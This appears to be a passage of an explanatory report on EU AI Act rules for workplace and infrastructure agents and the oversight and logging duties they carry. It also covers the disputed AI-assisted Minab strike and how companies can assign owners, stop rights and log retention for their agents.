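The same agent can become high-risk under EU law when its job changes. An agent that only matches workers to the hours they can work is probably not high-risk, but it becomes so if it starts giving unpopular shifts to workers who were late last month. Luna, the agent that recommended dismissing an employee of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, would have been doing high-risk work in the EU. A company that buys a general-purpose agent for ordering and then uses it to make such decisions about workers can also legally become its provider, which brings heavier duties.

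Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. The exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people, so an agent that ranks drivers by speed would have trouble qualifying.

The boundary is less clear for infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component to cover any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to its introduction, systems meant only for optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience do not have a safety function. An agent that schedules valve inspections for a gas network to save money could therefore fail to meet the first part of the definition but still meet the second, if a missed inspection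 could cause an explosion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to help with classification, but a company with a case this close should get legal advice.

The July amendments moved safety rules for AI in machines such as self-driving warehouse forklifts largely into the EU's machinery law.

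Some duties under the AI Act still apply to stock ordering. Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system, although the amended wording doesn't require any particular level of literacy. If an agent writes directly to people, such as a supplier's sales staff, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

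### What Articles 14 and 26 require

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This last requirement is a modest safeguard, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and there is little reason to think a warning alone would have changed this.

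The deployer's duties are on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Those that matter most for planning are these:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure the input data are relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls them
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk
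- keep the automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work

The second duty applies directly to moral crumple zones. An employer that names a shift supervisor as overseer, but gives them no time to check decisions or power to refuse them, would struggle to show that it had provided the required authority and support. However, the article doesn't set a minimum review time or say what share of errors a review must catch, so an employer could comply with its wording even if its reviews caught very few.

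These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that installs its rostering agent early to gain this exemption risks losing it, because providers often replace the language model inside an agent, and that could well count as a significant change.

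### The disputed strike in Minab

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and outsiders may not learn even the basic facts about military planning. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. EconoTimes says Bloomberg later reported that the Maven system, which the US military uses to plan strikes, had recommended the site. Erfan's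 *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter post, relays Bloomberg's finding that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into a strike faster and left fewer chances to check it. Several of these accounts could be true, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a system that uses old records. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings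 in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

### What a company can settle beforehand

A company can decide in advance who answers for each kind of decision. Singapore's framework also calls for companies to keep people accountable for what their agents do. Each kind of decision should have one named person responsible for it and a deputy, because people easily neglect a duty that belongs to everyone. Evidence from Srinivasan and colleagues supports this, although it concerns agents rather than employees. A single lead with authority did better than eight programmers who were all told they were responsible.

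The owner should usually be the person who sets the agent's limits, not the buyer who approves its orders. A purchasing manager can't check 400 orders a day but can decide how much the agent may spend. A register for the toner company might look like this:

| Decision | Owner | What the owner settles |
|---|---|---|
| Routine toner orders | Purchasing manager | Spending cap, approved suppliers, order size that needs a phone call |
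| Link to the supplier's software | Head of IT | Units, permissions, tests after every update |
| Budget shared by several agents | Finance director | Whose orders go first when money is short |
| Weekend roster | Warehouse manager | What the agent may consider, how staff can object |

In the case of the 4,800 cartridges, the head of IT would be responsible for the wrong unit and the purchasing manager for the missing spending cap. The buyer who approved the order would be responsible for neither. The third row is easy to forget because each department may have a careful owner for its own agent while nobody owns the budget they share.

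To establish what happened, the owner will need a log of what the agent read and when, each tool call and its result, the versions of the model and the instructions, and the limits in force. The log should also record what the approver saw on the screen, since a name and a time alone may make the approver look more responsible than they were. Each agent needs its own account, or the log won't show which one placed an order.

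Six months is too short to keep such logs, even though the AI Act allows it. In most US states, a buyer or seller of goods has four years to sue for breach of contract. Under the EU's new liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and can usually bring a claim up to ten years after the product went on the market. Storing the logs for longer also means keeping a longer record of how individual employees work, so the company should limit who can read them.

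Finally, someone must be allowed to stop the agent without first asking the owner. For purchasing, that could be any buyer on shift, but only the owner may restart it. Buyers should not have to fear a reprimand for stopping the agent by mistake, since a two-hour stop would only delay some toner orders that could wait. The rule also has to cover nights and weekends. When nobody is on call, the agent should have a much lower spending limit or place no orders until someone arrives.
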